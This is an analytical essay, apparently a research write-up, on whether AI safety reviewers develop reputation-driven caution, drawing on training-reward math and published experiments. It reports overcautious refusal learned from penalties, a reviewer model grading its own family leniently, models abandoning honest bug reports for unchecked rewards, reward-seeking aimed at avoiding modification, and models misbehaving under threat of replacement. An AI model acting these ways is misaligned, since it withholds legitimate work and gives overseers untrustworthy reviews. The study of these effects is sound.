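Anthropic, an expert observer of its own models, raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after disclosing incidents in which the models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reports that the company said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating and that the change reflected greater uncertainty. Here too, visible failures lowered trust by more than the formal argument required, though the rating concerns the models' behaviour and not the quality of their advice.

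### Whose record it is

A human adviser keeps her record when she changes jobs, but it is less clear who or what an AI adviser's record should belong to. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so separate reputations for judgement would make little sense. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are different models, but they share a developer and probably much of their training.

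Anthropic treats evidence about one model as partly evidence about the next. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think Opus 4.6 is safe, and includes an appendix on that model's continuity with its predecessors. The August *Risk Report* (2026) uses such experience in the same way, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 then carries over the August rating for misalignment.

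A record affects reputation less once it passes to a new version. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a new version has the same ability as the old one, and that otherwise it is equally likely to be able or not. If a failure lowers the old version's reputation from 0.5 to 0.333, the new version starts at 0.367. If a success raises the old version's reputation to 0.571, the new one starts at 0.557. The difference in reputation between success and failure shrinks by a fifth with each new version. So even a model that cared about its successors' standing would have weaker career concerns than one that kept its own record.

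If observers instead judge the whole family or the developer, a Claude reviewer would damage its own standing by criticising another Claude model, which gives it a reason to be lenient. When Anthropic tested for this kind of bias, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently if told that Claude had written them. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to do so. This suggests that Mythos 5, which reviewed Mythos 5.1's card, did not share the bias.

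Models from one family may also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's evaluators, most of which are Claude models. If they share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers, and a record of agreement is a less reliable measure of their ability.

The AI adviser may not know its record. While preparing the review of Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview would find information on Slack about its own review of Opus 4.7 and write a very similar review. Anthropic therefore told the reviewer to avoid discussions of earlier reviews, and gave Mythos 5 the same instruction in September.

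The repetition shows that a model's past advice can influence its present advice when the model has access to the earlier advice. It doesn't show concern for reputation, since copying an available example is a simpler explanation. The instruction also removes most of what claim (b) depends on, because a reviewer that follows it will not learn how people received its earlier work.

Developers also replace reviewers quickly. Mythos Preview reviewed the cards in April and May 2026, and Mythos 5 had taken over by August. If an oversight took eleven months to discover, as the classifier gap did, Mythos Preview would have stopped reviewing long before anyone found it.

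## A developer's training reward compared with an employer's wage

An employer's wage affects advice because the adviser anticipates it. A developer's training reward comes after the advice and changes the model's weights, making high-scoring behaviour more common whatever its cause. The reward can therefore affect later advice even if the model doesn't anticipate it, so a trained adviser has career concerns only if something in its training creates them.

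### Scoring each episode alone

A developer might give a model g points for recommending a release that succeeds, deduct ℓ points for recommending one that fails, and give nothing for a "hold". Training would then push the model towards a cutoff of ℓ/(g + ℓ), for the same reason that L/(G + L) is the best cutoff.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out the strength of such a push for a widely used kind of training. The model answers the same prompt n times, and the algorithm makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If the model says "release" with probability h, the expected push towards "release" is

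(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × [pg − (1 − p)ℓ].

The factors outside the square brackets are never negative, so the direction depends only on the expression inside them, which is the average reward for saying "release" at confidence p.

The model's track record does not appear in this formula, so it can affect the advice only by changing p. If a model with a cutoff of 0.8 lowers its confidence from 0.85 to 0.7 after processing a list of its past failures, its advice changes to "hold", but its cutoff stays at 0.8. Claim (b), that caution grows with reputation, therefore fails.

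Claim (a), that career concerns make advice too cautious, also fails. If g and ℓ are in the same proportion as the organisation's G and L, the model learns the best cutoff. If they are not, the model will be too cautious or too bold, but to the same degree whether its record is good or bad. Lukyanov and colleagues give their human adviser the same direct stake, and she is too cautious only because she also weighs a career penalty.

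Experiments on models with no reputation to protect confirm that the ratio of penalty to reward controls a model's caution. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of a small language model on logic puzzles. Each copy earned 1 point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", but the deduction for a wrong answer differed. The copy trained with no deduction almost always answered and was wrong about 15 per cent of the time. The copies trained with deductions of 1, 2 or 5 points declined 5 to 15 per cent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of the hard ones, and their error rates were below 2 per cent. On mathematics problems, raising the deduction from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent and raised abstentions from almost none to 34 per cent.

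A developer can also choose the cutoff directly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ points for a right answer and deducts τ for a wrong one, so τ is the cutoff. It points out that this gives the model an incentive to follow the cutoff but does not ensure that the model knows its true chance of success. *TIAR* (2026) notes that the common scheme of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining fixes the cutoff at 0.5 for every question.

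Training can miss the intended cutoff because many developers divide each score by the spread of scores in its group. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is "release" and the other seven are "hold". After the division, a successful release counts as +2.65 and a failed one as −2.65, whether the developer deducted 1 point for the failure or 9. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the learned cutoff moves to 0.5 when the model rarely picks the option that can fail. A developer who wanted a cutoff of 0.9 would then get an adviser that still recommended some releases at a confidence of 0.6.

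Each claim requires an added career term, meaning a gain or loss that depends on how the outcome changes the model's later use, scores or survival.

### Continued use that depends on the record

The most direct way to add a career term is to train the model over a series of consultations, add up its points, and end the series if its record becomes too bad. Let g and ℓ both be 1, so that the cutoff without a career term is 0.5. Suppose one failure ends the series, and further use is worth V points. The model's total is then

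- 1 + V if it says "release" and the release succeeds;
- −1 if it says "release" and the release fails;
- V if it says "hold".

A "hold" keeps V safe for the same reason that it protects the expert in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, since nobody learns anything from it. Saying "release" gives the higher total when p(1 + V) − (1 − p) is greater than V, which simplifies to

p > (1 + V)/(2 + V).

At V = 3 the cutoff is 0.8, so the model holds back every case between 0.5 and 0.8, although releasing would be better for the organisation. This is claim (a), and it results entirely from how the developer adds up the points.

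Now suppose the developer ends the series only after a second failure. Further use is worth 4 with a clean record and 3 after one failure.

| Track record | Total if release succeeds | Total if release fails | Total for "hold" | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 + 4 = 5 | −1 + 3 = 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| One failure | 1 + 3 = 4 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 3 | 0.80 |

The model with the worse record is more cautious, which is the opposite of claim (b). A first failure reduces the value of further use by 1 point, and a second reduces it by 3.

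These values are realistic for a fairly long series of consultations. Suppose the model's confidence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and after each consultation there is a 1 in 31 chance that use ends for unrelated reasons. Further use is then worth exactly 3 points after one failure, which gives a cutoff of 0.80, and about 4.4 points with a clean record, which gives a cutoff of 0.71.

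The pattern can reverse if a better record brings more consultations but any failure ends them all. Under this rule, a newcomer with V = 1 has a cutoff of 0.67 and an established model with V = 8 has a cutoff of 0.9, as claim (b) predicts. But the rule makes little sense for a developer who wants good advice, because one failure is hardly a reason to dismiss an adviser with a strong record.

If the model has no access to its record, training can teach it only a single cutoff, which may be too high but can't depend on reputation. There is a career term only if the algorithm credits each recommendation with the points that come later. Scoring every consultation separately removes that term, even if the developer stops using models that fail.

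### Graders who know the record

The score for a single answer can also include a career term. A grader might deduct an extra point for a failed release when the model has a good record, because the grader expected better. With g and ℓ equal to 1, the cutoff is then 0.67 for a model with a good record and 0.5 for any other. If the grader instead halves the usual deduction for a model with a good record, that model's cutoff falls to 0.33.

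A bad record moves the cutoff only if it changes the grader's scores for "release" and "hold" by different amounts. If it lowers every score by half a point, the cutoff stays where it is, because the training algorithm compares answers to the same prompt with one another.

AI graders respond to information about the past. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight language models to score 20 fixed texts, sometimes adding that the text was a revision and giving a low earlier score. They drew that score at random, so it contained no information about quality. Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when they saw it. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the share of texts that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. Telling a grader to ignore the earlier score did not remove the effect.

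In that experiment, the earlier score was for the text rather than its author and was always below the pass mark, so the study doesn't show how graders treat an adviser with a good record. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested the effect of labeling a research proposal as the AI judge's own work or someone else's. The labels raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. Information about authorship can shift a grader's scores in either direction, so a developer could not assume that it would make the model more cautious.

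Training can teach the model one cutoff for good records and another for bad ones, even if the model doesn't understand the grader's bias. The prompt only has to contain some sign of the model's record. An automatic check of the outcome prevents this, because it never uses the record.

### Selection among checkpoints

Developers train several versions of a model and keep the ones they like. If they weigh visible failures heavily when choosing, they keep cautious versions even when the training reward contains no career term.

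Suppose a developer tries two checkpoints on ten cases each and discards any checkpoint that recommends a release that fails. Both are well calibrated, and their confidence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One uses the best cutoff, 0.5, and earns an average of 0.25 points per case. The other uses a cutoff of 0.8 and earns 0.16. The better adviser has a 26 per cent chance of passing the trial, compared with 82 per cent for the overcautious one.

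Selection can shape a model's behaviour even if the model has no information about its record or the selection. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that tendencies gain influence if they lead a model to behave in ways that get it selected. This selection includes developers' repeated testing as well as the training reward.

Selection can also favour behaviour whose benefit comes only later. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners rewarded only for the present step. In one test, a learner played a repeated game against its past self, and cooperating reduced its present reward but raised its reward in the next round. Learners given ordinary training mostly ignored the future benefit. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst fifth of the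 learners with copies of the best fifth. This could produce high rates of cooperation, although the reward for each step was unchanged.

A developer who compared advisers after long simulated careers might, in the same way, select for advisers that protect their records. Krueger and colleagues found a partial remedy in moving learners between environments so that none benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulation of content recommendation.

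Selection could make claim (a) true much more easily than claim (b). It would favour caution that grows with reputation only if the trials showed the checkpoints both good and bad records and penalised failures more heavily when the record was good.

### Imitating cautious experts

A language model first learns by predicting human text, and much expert advice comes from people with careers to protect. The model may therefore learn to hedge as they do, even though it has none of their reasons. Cues that accompany cautious advice in human writing, such as a professional title or a description of a distinguished record, would be enough to trigger the hedging.

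Later training by reward weakens this habit but may not remove it, because developers often add an anchor, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Che and colleagues calculate the result for a simplified model in which training can adjust each prompt separately. Training then settles where

log-odds of the risky answer = starting log-odds + (average reward)/β,

where β is the strength of the anchor. Suppose imitation leaves a model saying "release" only 12 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of −2. With g = ℓ = 1 and β = 0.05, at the upper end of the range that Che and colleagues give as typical, the model comes to favour "release" at a confidence of 0.55 instead of 0.5. At β = 0.001 the figure is 0.501.

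If the model had this habit only when the prompt described it as eminent, the remaining difference would be a small version of claim (b). But studies of people give little reason to expect this pattern. Younger fund managers and analysts are generally more cautious than older ones, and only Graham's study of investment newsletters clearly linked herding to a high reputation.

Imitation could matter more in cases that rewarded training never covers. Developers make few major release decisions and may never train a model on anything like one. The model's advice would then depend on what it had learned from human text and from other kinds of questions.

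### Reasoning about the effects of an answer

A model could have something close to a real career concern if it reasoned about what would happen to it after it gave its advice. This requires the most of the model, which has to expect that people will learn the outcome and trace it to the advice, predict how they will then retrain or replace it, and act to influence what they do.

A reward-seeking model loses nothing by being withdrawn from use if it places no value on future episodes. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes models that seek reward only in the current episode from models that also seek it for later episodes or other copies. Among the reward-seeking models that might appear soon, the post tentatively puts 55 per cent on the first kind. It puts 25 per cent on models of the second kind that would hide their longer-term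 aims during training, and 20 per cent on those that would not.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a motive even closer to a career concern. A fitness-seeker pursues influence over what the AI does once it is in use, or something that leads directly to such influence. This aim can conflict with seeking reward. If developers openly offered high reward for bad behaviour, to find models that would take the offer, a pure reward-seeker would accept, while a model that sought continued influence would decline.

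Such a model would not necessarily be cautious, since it would give the advice it expected its developers to favour. If the developers replaced reviewers that delayed profitable products, it would advise release, like the stock analysts whose optimism helped their careers. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what a grader would reward. Its definition of reward-seeking includes models that value approval for its own sake and models that use approval to avoid modification or gain influence, and only the second motive resembles a career concern.

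### Treating AI agents as employees

Several recent papers apply the economics of employment to AI agents, and most assume that the agents care about future income, which is in doubt here. Zhang and colleagues model an agent that maximises discounted profit over an unlimited future. Losing reputation hurts this agent because it lowers future income. The assumption would fit a system trained on a company's long-run profits, but not one trained on separate episodes.

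Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) state in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that private information does no harm when an agent shares its supervisor's goals. Their argument depends on a conflict of goals, and as evidence they cite simulations in which models misbehaved after learning that they faced replacement. These simulations show that a threat stated in the prompt can change a model's behaviour. A career concern would have to affect advice in ordinary cases, where nobody has mentioned replacement.

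Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, includes the value of future employment in the agent's payoff. Replacement ends the agent's continuity, so it corresponds to giving the future no weight. Su also counts something as an incentive only if it is part of how the agent decides.

Su then ran 240 trials with two language models on tasks with checkable answers. Mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing the resources that the system allocated to each task raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, but more resources can improve performance even if the model has no motive to succeed. Su's results on long-term employment come from a simulation in which the agent is programmed to respond to incentives.

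In 2025, Mohamadi and colleagues also found that models responded little to stated stakes. They told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points and that "I don't know" was allowed. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time, while more than 10 per cent of their answers were wrong. Newer models may respond better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will act on a consequence just because it has been told about it.

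### What a developer can do that an employer cannot

Holmström's firm can't protect a timid manager with a constant wage, because a manager whose reputation improves can leave for a better offer. An AI model can't leave, so its developer can score its advice the same way however good its reputation becomes. But if customers abandon products after public failures, competition may lead the developer to increase ℓ, and the model will then learn the developer's caution through an ordinary penalty.

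Employers can rarely fine an adviser for a failed project, and Lukyanov and colleagues allow only payments of zero or more on top of her salary. But a developer can set a training reward to any number, so it can match the organisation's real gains and losses, for example by giving 1 point for a success and deducting 9 for a failure.

Reward points also cost a developer nothing, whereas an employer has to pay wages. In Lukyanov and colleagues' model, the organisation never removes all of the excess caution, because near the best cutoff a little extra caution loses almost no project value but saves a noticeable amount of pay. In their numerical example, the adviser requires evidence of at least 0.550 if nobody corrects her. The best cutoff is 0.500, and the organisation settles for 0.515. A developer saves nothing by leaving some excess caution in place. Its main expense is finding out which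 releases would have succeeded.

An employer can also make an adviser less cautious by promising that one failure won't end her job, if she believes the promise. In the retention example, the developer can get the same result by fixing the number of consultations in advance. A failure then doesn't affect further use, and the cutoff returns to 0.5.

The developer can also show many copies of the model the same case, with slightly stronger evidence each time, to find where the advice changes from "hold" to "release". A human adviser would remember the earlier versions. If an update makes the model worse, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint.

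Zhang and colleagues note that one agent can work many jobs at once through copies, so its record can grow very quickly. Observers would soon be almost certain of its ability, so even a model that cared about its reputation would have little reason to be extra cautious in any ordinary case.

A developer can also leave the record out of the prompt so that the cutoff can't depend on it, but the model then loses honest evidence about how far to trust its own judgement. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses another use of hiding earlier tests. If a developer tests a system repeatedly and the system keeps no memory of the tests, it can't tell whether its present task is a test or the real one. A system that shares the developer's aims loses nothing by this, but one with other aims has to weigh acting on them now against the risk of being caught in a test.

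### Mistakes that training does not correct

Training pushes a model toward the cutoff ℓ/(g + ℓ), but an overcautious model may take a long time to get there. The developer sees real outcomes only after a release, so training on them suffers from selective feedback.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.8. An overconfident model gives a confidence of 0.9 to cases that succeed only 70 per cent of the time. About three in ten of the releases it recommends fail, so the developer can detect the error and correct it. An underconfident model gives a confidence of 0.7 to cases that would succeed 90 per cent of the time. It always recommends holding, so it receives zero reward and produces no outcomes that would reveal its error. If the developer went ahead with one in twenty of these cases anyway, it would need about 200 cases to collect ten outcomes. Few developers would accept such an experiment with releases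 that might be dangerous.

Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. People avoid options they underestimate, so they never discover the mistake, but they keep trying options they overestimate and eventually correct their view. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) proves that the bias appears even when a bad impression only makes people try an option less often. It also cites field data in which the effect helps explain how much risk executives take.

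In learning theory, the same problem is called apple tasting, because a grader learns whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) studies learners that see the correct label only after predicting "yes". It proves that they can learn any class of rules that is learnable with full feedback, even without making random choices. Learning can therefore still be possible with selective feedback, but the learner has to say "yes" often enough to see the labels it needs.

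Following a warning can also destroy evidence, as in Lashkery and Lukyanov's model. If a reviewer says "hold" and engineers then add safeguards, a later safe release is weak evidence for or against the original advice.

Even when the developer knows every answer, a model that has nearly stopped choosing the risky option learns slowly. The factor h(1 − h) in Bottman and Oblomkov's formula is 0.25 when the model says "release" half the time, but about 0.01 when it says so once in a hundred answers. At that rate, only about one in thirteen groups of eight answers contains a "release" to compare with the "holds". Under the formula, the push is equally weak when the model almost always says "release". But in actual use that model would keep producing failures that people could notice, while a model that always said "hold" would not.

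Che and colleagues deducted points for wrong answers and trained a small model on some questions it could answer reliably and many it could not. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering the questions it knew fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94 per cent of the time. The model uses the same weights for easy and hard questions, so the penalties on the hard ones also made it less likely to answer the easy ones. When the researchers removed the rewards for the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

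The small model had not recovered after 8,000 steps. A larger one stayed almost silent for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a similar but shorter lapse with a deduction of 10 points. Their model refused 97 per cent of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10 per cent by step 300. With a deduction of 20 points, it ended up refusing everything. Holmström's manager also stops proposing projects, but she does so because of what observers would infer from a failure, whereas these models had no observers.

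Test cases with known answers avoid part of the problem. A developer can ask for advice on older models whose behaviour in use is now well known, or on models in which it has planted a flaw. It can then score a recommendation to release without releasing anything, and count how many good models the adviser would have held back. The adviser still has to recommend release sometimes for training to reinforce it, and what it learns from the test cases has to carry over to new ones.

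The score must also depend on whether each verdict is right. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to judge computer programs, half of which contained a planted bug. Their reward gave b points for the verdict "correct" without checking it, and r points for the verdict "buggy" if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. On a buggy program, "correct" always earned b, while an honest attempt earned r only if the input worked, which happened with probability p, for an average of pr. Most runs with pr well below b ended with the model abandoning honest reports, but no run with pr above b ended that way.

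One of the models found a working input 73.5 per cent of the time, so a proven bug had to earn at least 1.36 times as much as an unchecked "correct". A safety reviewer that has to prove its criticism, but whose reassurance nobody can check, could learn to approve flawed models even if it had no concern for its reputation. Raising the reward for criticism too far causes the opposite error. When a proven bug earned three times as much as an unchecked "correct", both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

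## What language models have been observed to do

If a language model had a career concern, its recommendation would depend on its track record even when its confidence in the risky option stayed the same. To test this directly, researchers could give a model the same evidence with different track records, ask it to say "release" or "hold", and check that the records had not changed its confidence. No published experiment appears to have done this, and no one appears to have tried language models in the reputational cheap-talk game that Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani ran with people. Existing experiments each cover one part of the question, such as whether models avoid risk in general or how they respond to a recent failure.

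### Experiments that give the model a future

In half of Su's 240 trials, the prompt included the warning that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". When every task went to the same small model, it solved 90 per cent of them without the warning and 86.7 per cent with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. False claims of success, another possible sign of trying to look competent, rose only from zero to one in 60.

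These results do not support the assumption that a model values its further use, at least when the only sign of future use is a sentence in the prompt. They provide little evidence about caution because the tasks involved work such as finding a free slot in several calendars, and the model had no option equivalent to "hold". Three of the four kinds of task were also so easy that a warning could hardly have improved the results.

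In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), four models act as expert sellers and four others buy from them, either once or for 16 rounds. Each model's prompt lists its own earlier choices and their results. Comparing the one-round and 16-round games can show whether sellers behave differently when they will meet the same buyers again. The comparison can't isolate the effect of a seller's record, because that record comes from the seller's own earlier choices, and sellers with different records may also face different situations. The prompt also includes instructions to find a strategy and plan ahead, so a seller that protected its reputation might only be following instructions.

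A reputation penalty that would deter a perfectly rational seller may not deter a language model. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) designs such penalties for AI agents that trade on online marketplaces, and points out that these agents respond to the wording of their prompts and do not reliably act in their own interest. The cutoff models, by contrast, all assume an adviser who works out what observers will conclude and acts accordingly.

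### Attitudes to risk

Researchers know much more about how models handle risk when nobody's reputation is involved. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) asked 30 models how much of 10 dollars they would put into an asset that was equally likely to double the money or lose it. The models varied widely but leaned towards risk aversion.

The researchers then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. When they asked about its attitude to risk, the retrained model described itself as risk-averse in 98 per cent of its answers, while the original had mostly described itself as neutral. The retrained model also invested less, and instructing it to seek risk did not easily reverse the change.

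The bet in this test gains nothing on average, so a model loses nothing on average by refusing it. As a release decision, it has equal gain and loss, so the best cutoff is 0.5, which is exactly the chance of success. Refusing shows a preference for safety, but it doesn't show that the model's cutoff is above the best one.

Another of their tests comes closer to showing caution that makes a model less useful. The models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and scored how much each company was likely to invest. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for a version trained only on harmless answers and 0.001 for the version trained on all three kinds. Training only on harmless answers lowered the scores but made them better predictors of actual investment, while training on all three kinds made the model so cautious that its scores no longer reliably predicted investment.

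This resembles claim (a), that career concerns make advice too cautious, but the cause was training that had nothing to do with a track record. Claim (a) also doesn't require risk aversion, since the overcautious adviser Lukyanov and colleagues describe is risk-neutral.

The models in that study are now old, and later studies have found both caution and risk-taking. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared two models with survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, using choices between lotteries. Both models were more risk-averse than the people, though OpenAI's o1-mini was closer to human choices. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) tested successive OpenAI models on a gambling task and found that the newer ones took more risks. Their loss aversion fell below neutral, meaning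 that a loss affected their choices less than a gain of the same size. An adviser that weighed losses and gains this way would recommend some releases below the best cutoff.

Asking for practical advice can also make models less cautious. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) on the same statistical relationships in an academic setting and in prompts that asked for practical advice. The models were properly cautious about inferring causes from the data in 92 to 100 per cent of their answers in the academic setting, but in only 7 to 18 per cent when asked for advice. The paper tentatively suggests that the pressure to give a concrete recommendation suppresses this caution.

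A safety reviewer with this habit would leave out its reservations just when someone asked for a verdict. A model could omit its doubts and still say "hold", so missing caveats don't prove a low cutoff. But the result makes it hard to assume that today's models are cautious advisers by default.

Models respond to some direct stakes. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) had models play a card game and made it more expensive to enter each hand. Most models then entered fewer hands and raised their bets less often, but the size and form of the change differed. Some became more cautious in every respect, while others kept playing and only became less aggressive. This fits the assumption that a direct stake can move a cutoff, but it contrasts with Mohamadi and colleagues' finding that models seldom declined to answer, however many points they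 would lose for a mistake. Neither experiment put the model's reputation at stake.

### A preference for doing nothing

Language models tend to recommend leaving things as they are in moral dilemmas, and advice to "hold" a release often does the same. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger preference for inaction (omission bias) than the people did.

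A second study, with 490 people, replicated the result and found another bias. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so the wording of a question could change the advice even when the action stayed the same. Cheung and colleagues did not find this tendency in people.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias in 13 models with 218 pairs of stories. The stories in each pair differ in what will happen if nobody steps in. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend could end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" to both questions recommends inaction each time, although the deer goes on suffering in the first version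 and dies quickly in the second.

The table gives the results for eight of the models, as percentages of the pairs. The numbers after Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 are the models' sizes in billions of weights.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
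| Llama 3.1, 70 | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

The larger model had less omission bias in both of these families and in a third, Qwen. Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o chose action both times more often than they chose inaction both times, so not every model leans towards doing nothing.

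These rates probably overstate how often the bias appears in ordinary use. The researchers kept only stories on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing different moral philosophers. The average rate of double inaction for their eight main models was about 12 per cent on the excluded stories, compared with 30 per cent on those kept.

The models also had to answer without reasoning. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning first, the average rate of double inaction fell from 30 to 14 per cent, but double action rose from 6 to 14 per cent. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best case against it raised double inaction to 40 per cent. Lee, Song and colleagues suggest that a model that commits early to inaction then uses its reasoning to justify that choice.

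In every story, answering "no" means not acting, so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. GPT-4o, the exception to this tendency in their study, had the lowest rate of double inaction among the 13 models, which suggests that the tendency may account for part of the result.

Omission bias and a habit of answering "no" could each look like reputational caution if someone asks a language model "Should we release?". But if a launch will go ahead unless a reviewer stops it, omission bias favours the release, and so does a habit of answering "no" to "Should we stop the launch?". Concern for reputation would still favour stopping the launch, because in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model the safe option protects the adviser whether or not it requires somebody to act. Omission bias is therefore not evidence that a language model's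 advice depends on what observers will learn.

### Caution that comes with a description

A model may also become cautious because the prompt describes a cautious kind of person. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models 400 descriptions of imaginary people and asked them to act as each one. The models had $10 to divide between a share fund and safer government bonds. Llama 3 8B put an average of $6.51 into shares when it played people in their twenties and $4.31 when it played people in their fifties. OLMo 2 7B put in an average of $6.97 and $6.40 for the same age groups.

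However, when the models compared gambles with guaranteed sums of money, age made no significant difference to their estimated attitudes to risk.

The investment result supports the idea that a model can imitate caution without any reason of its own for it. It also shows how easily such imitation could be mistaken for evidence of claim (b), that caution grows with reputation. A prompt that gives an adviser a long and distinguished record also suggests that the adviser is older, and a model that associates age with caution might then answer "hold" more often.

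The models may be imitating the general population rather than professional investors. In the general population, willingness to take risks declines with age, but the older fund managers whom Chevalier and Ellison studied took more risk than the younger ones. A model that imitated professional investors would have shown the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. The imaginary people in Liu and colleagues' experiment were also investing their own money and had no record as advisers, so the experiment does not show how a reputation described to a model affects its advice.

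### After a success or a failure

Claim (b) predicts that a failure makes an adviser bolder, while honest self-doubt would make her more cautious. Models can also become bolder after a failure for reasons unrelated to reputation.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) let six models play a slot machine. It paid out three times the bet 30 per cent of the time, so each bet lost 10 per cent on average. The models started with 100 dollars and could stop at any time. When they could also choose how much to bet, they raised the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58 per cent after a loss and 28 per cent after a win.

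Part of that difference would appear even if the model never changed its bet. A model that bets 20 dollars out of 100 and loses has 80 left, so betting 20 again raises the share it bets from 20 to 25 per cent. If it wins, it has 140, and the same bet is only 14 per cent. The averages also count every fall in the share as zero, which makes both figures larger.

A further test gives clearer evidence. Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when the researchers fixed its bet at 70 dollars, and in 5 per cent when it chose one bet and had to keep it. When it could choose a new bet every round, with the same maximum, it went bankrupt in 85 per cent of games. With a fixed bet, it usually stopped after its first loss.

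The same kind of failure led the model to withdraw under one set of rules and keep gambling under another. A choice between "release" and "hold" is closer to the fixed bet, unless the organisation also offers a smaller release. But a test of claim (b) must still allow for loss-chasing, since both would make an adviser bolder after a failure. The losses in this game were due to chance and were not evidence of the model's ability, so it had no reputation at stake.

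The same study found that a target can increase risk-taking. In a second game, every investment lost money on average, so the best choice was to leave. Asking the models to set their own goals raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 per cent, while an instruction to maximise their final balance made no difference. Models with a goal also raised that goal during play in almost half of the games. A reviewer that set itself a target, such as a number of successful launches, might become bolder after a failure because it had fallen behind. Most of the six models are small, and all are now old, so the effects may differ in size for current reviewers.

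A record can influence a model simply as text. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that operate other programs by writing commands. It measured how likely each model was to write a command before and after the transcript showed that command failing with an error message. The recorded failure made all six models more likely to write the command again. When the models always chose the most likely next piece of text, they wrote exactly the same command in 19 per cent of cases after the failure and in none before it.

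Most of the effect came from the command being in the transcript. But in a separate test on repairing programs, the error message made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed version.

A list of past advice could have a similar effect. After five entries of "release", a small model might output "release" again even if all five had failed. Anthropic's reviewer wrote a very similar review after finding its earlier one on Slack, so a large model may also copy its past advice. A model can do this without judging why the earlier advice succeeded or failed.

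Self-doubt and reputational caution both require a model to learn something from its record, and models may fail to do this. *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025) tested models that recommended products to a series of simulated customers and could see the history of earlier conversations. None of the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models reliably chose better products as that history grew.

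The history in that experiment was mainly useful for learning what customers wanted. A model might find it easier to learn how often its own advice had failed, and newer models may also do better. Still, the result is a reason to check that a model has understood its record before attributing a change in its advice to reputation.

### Thinking about its own training

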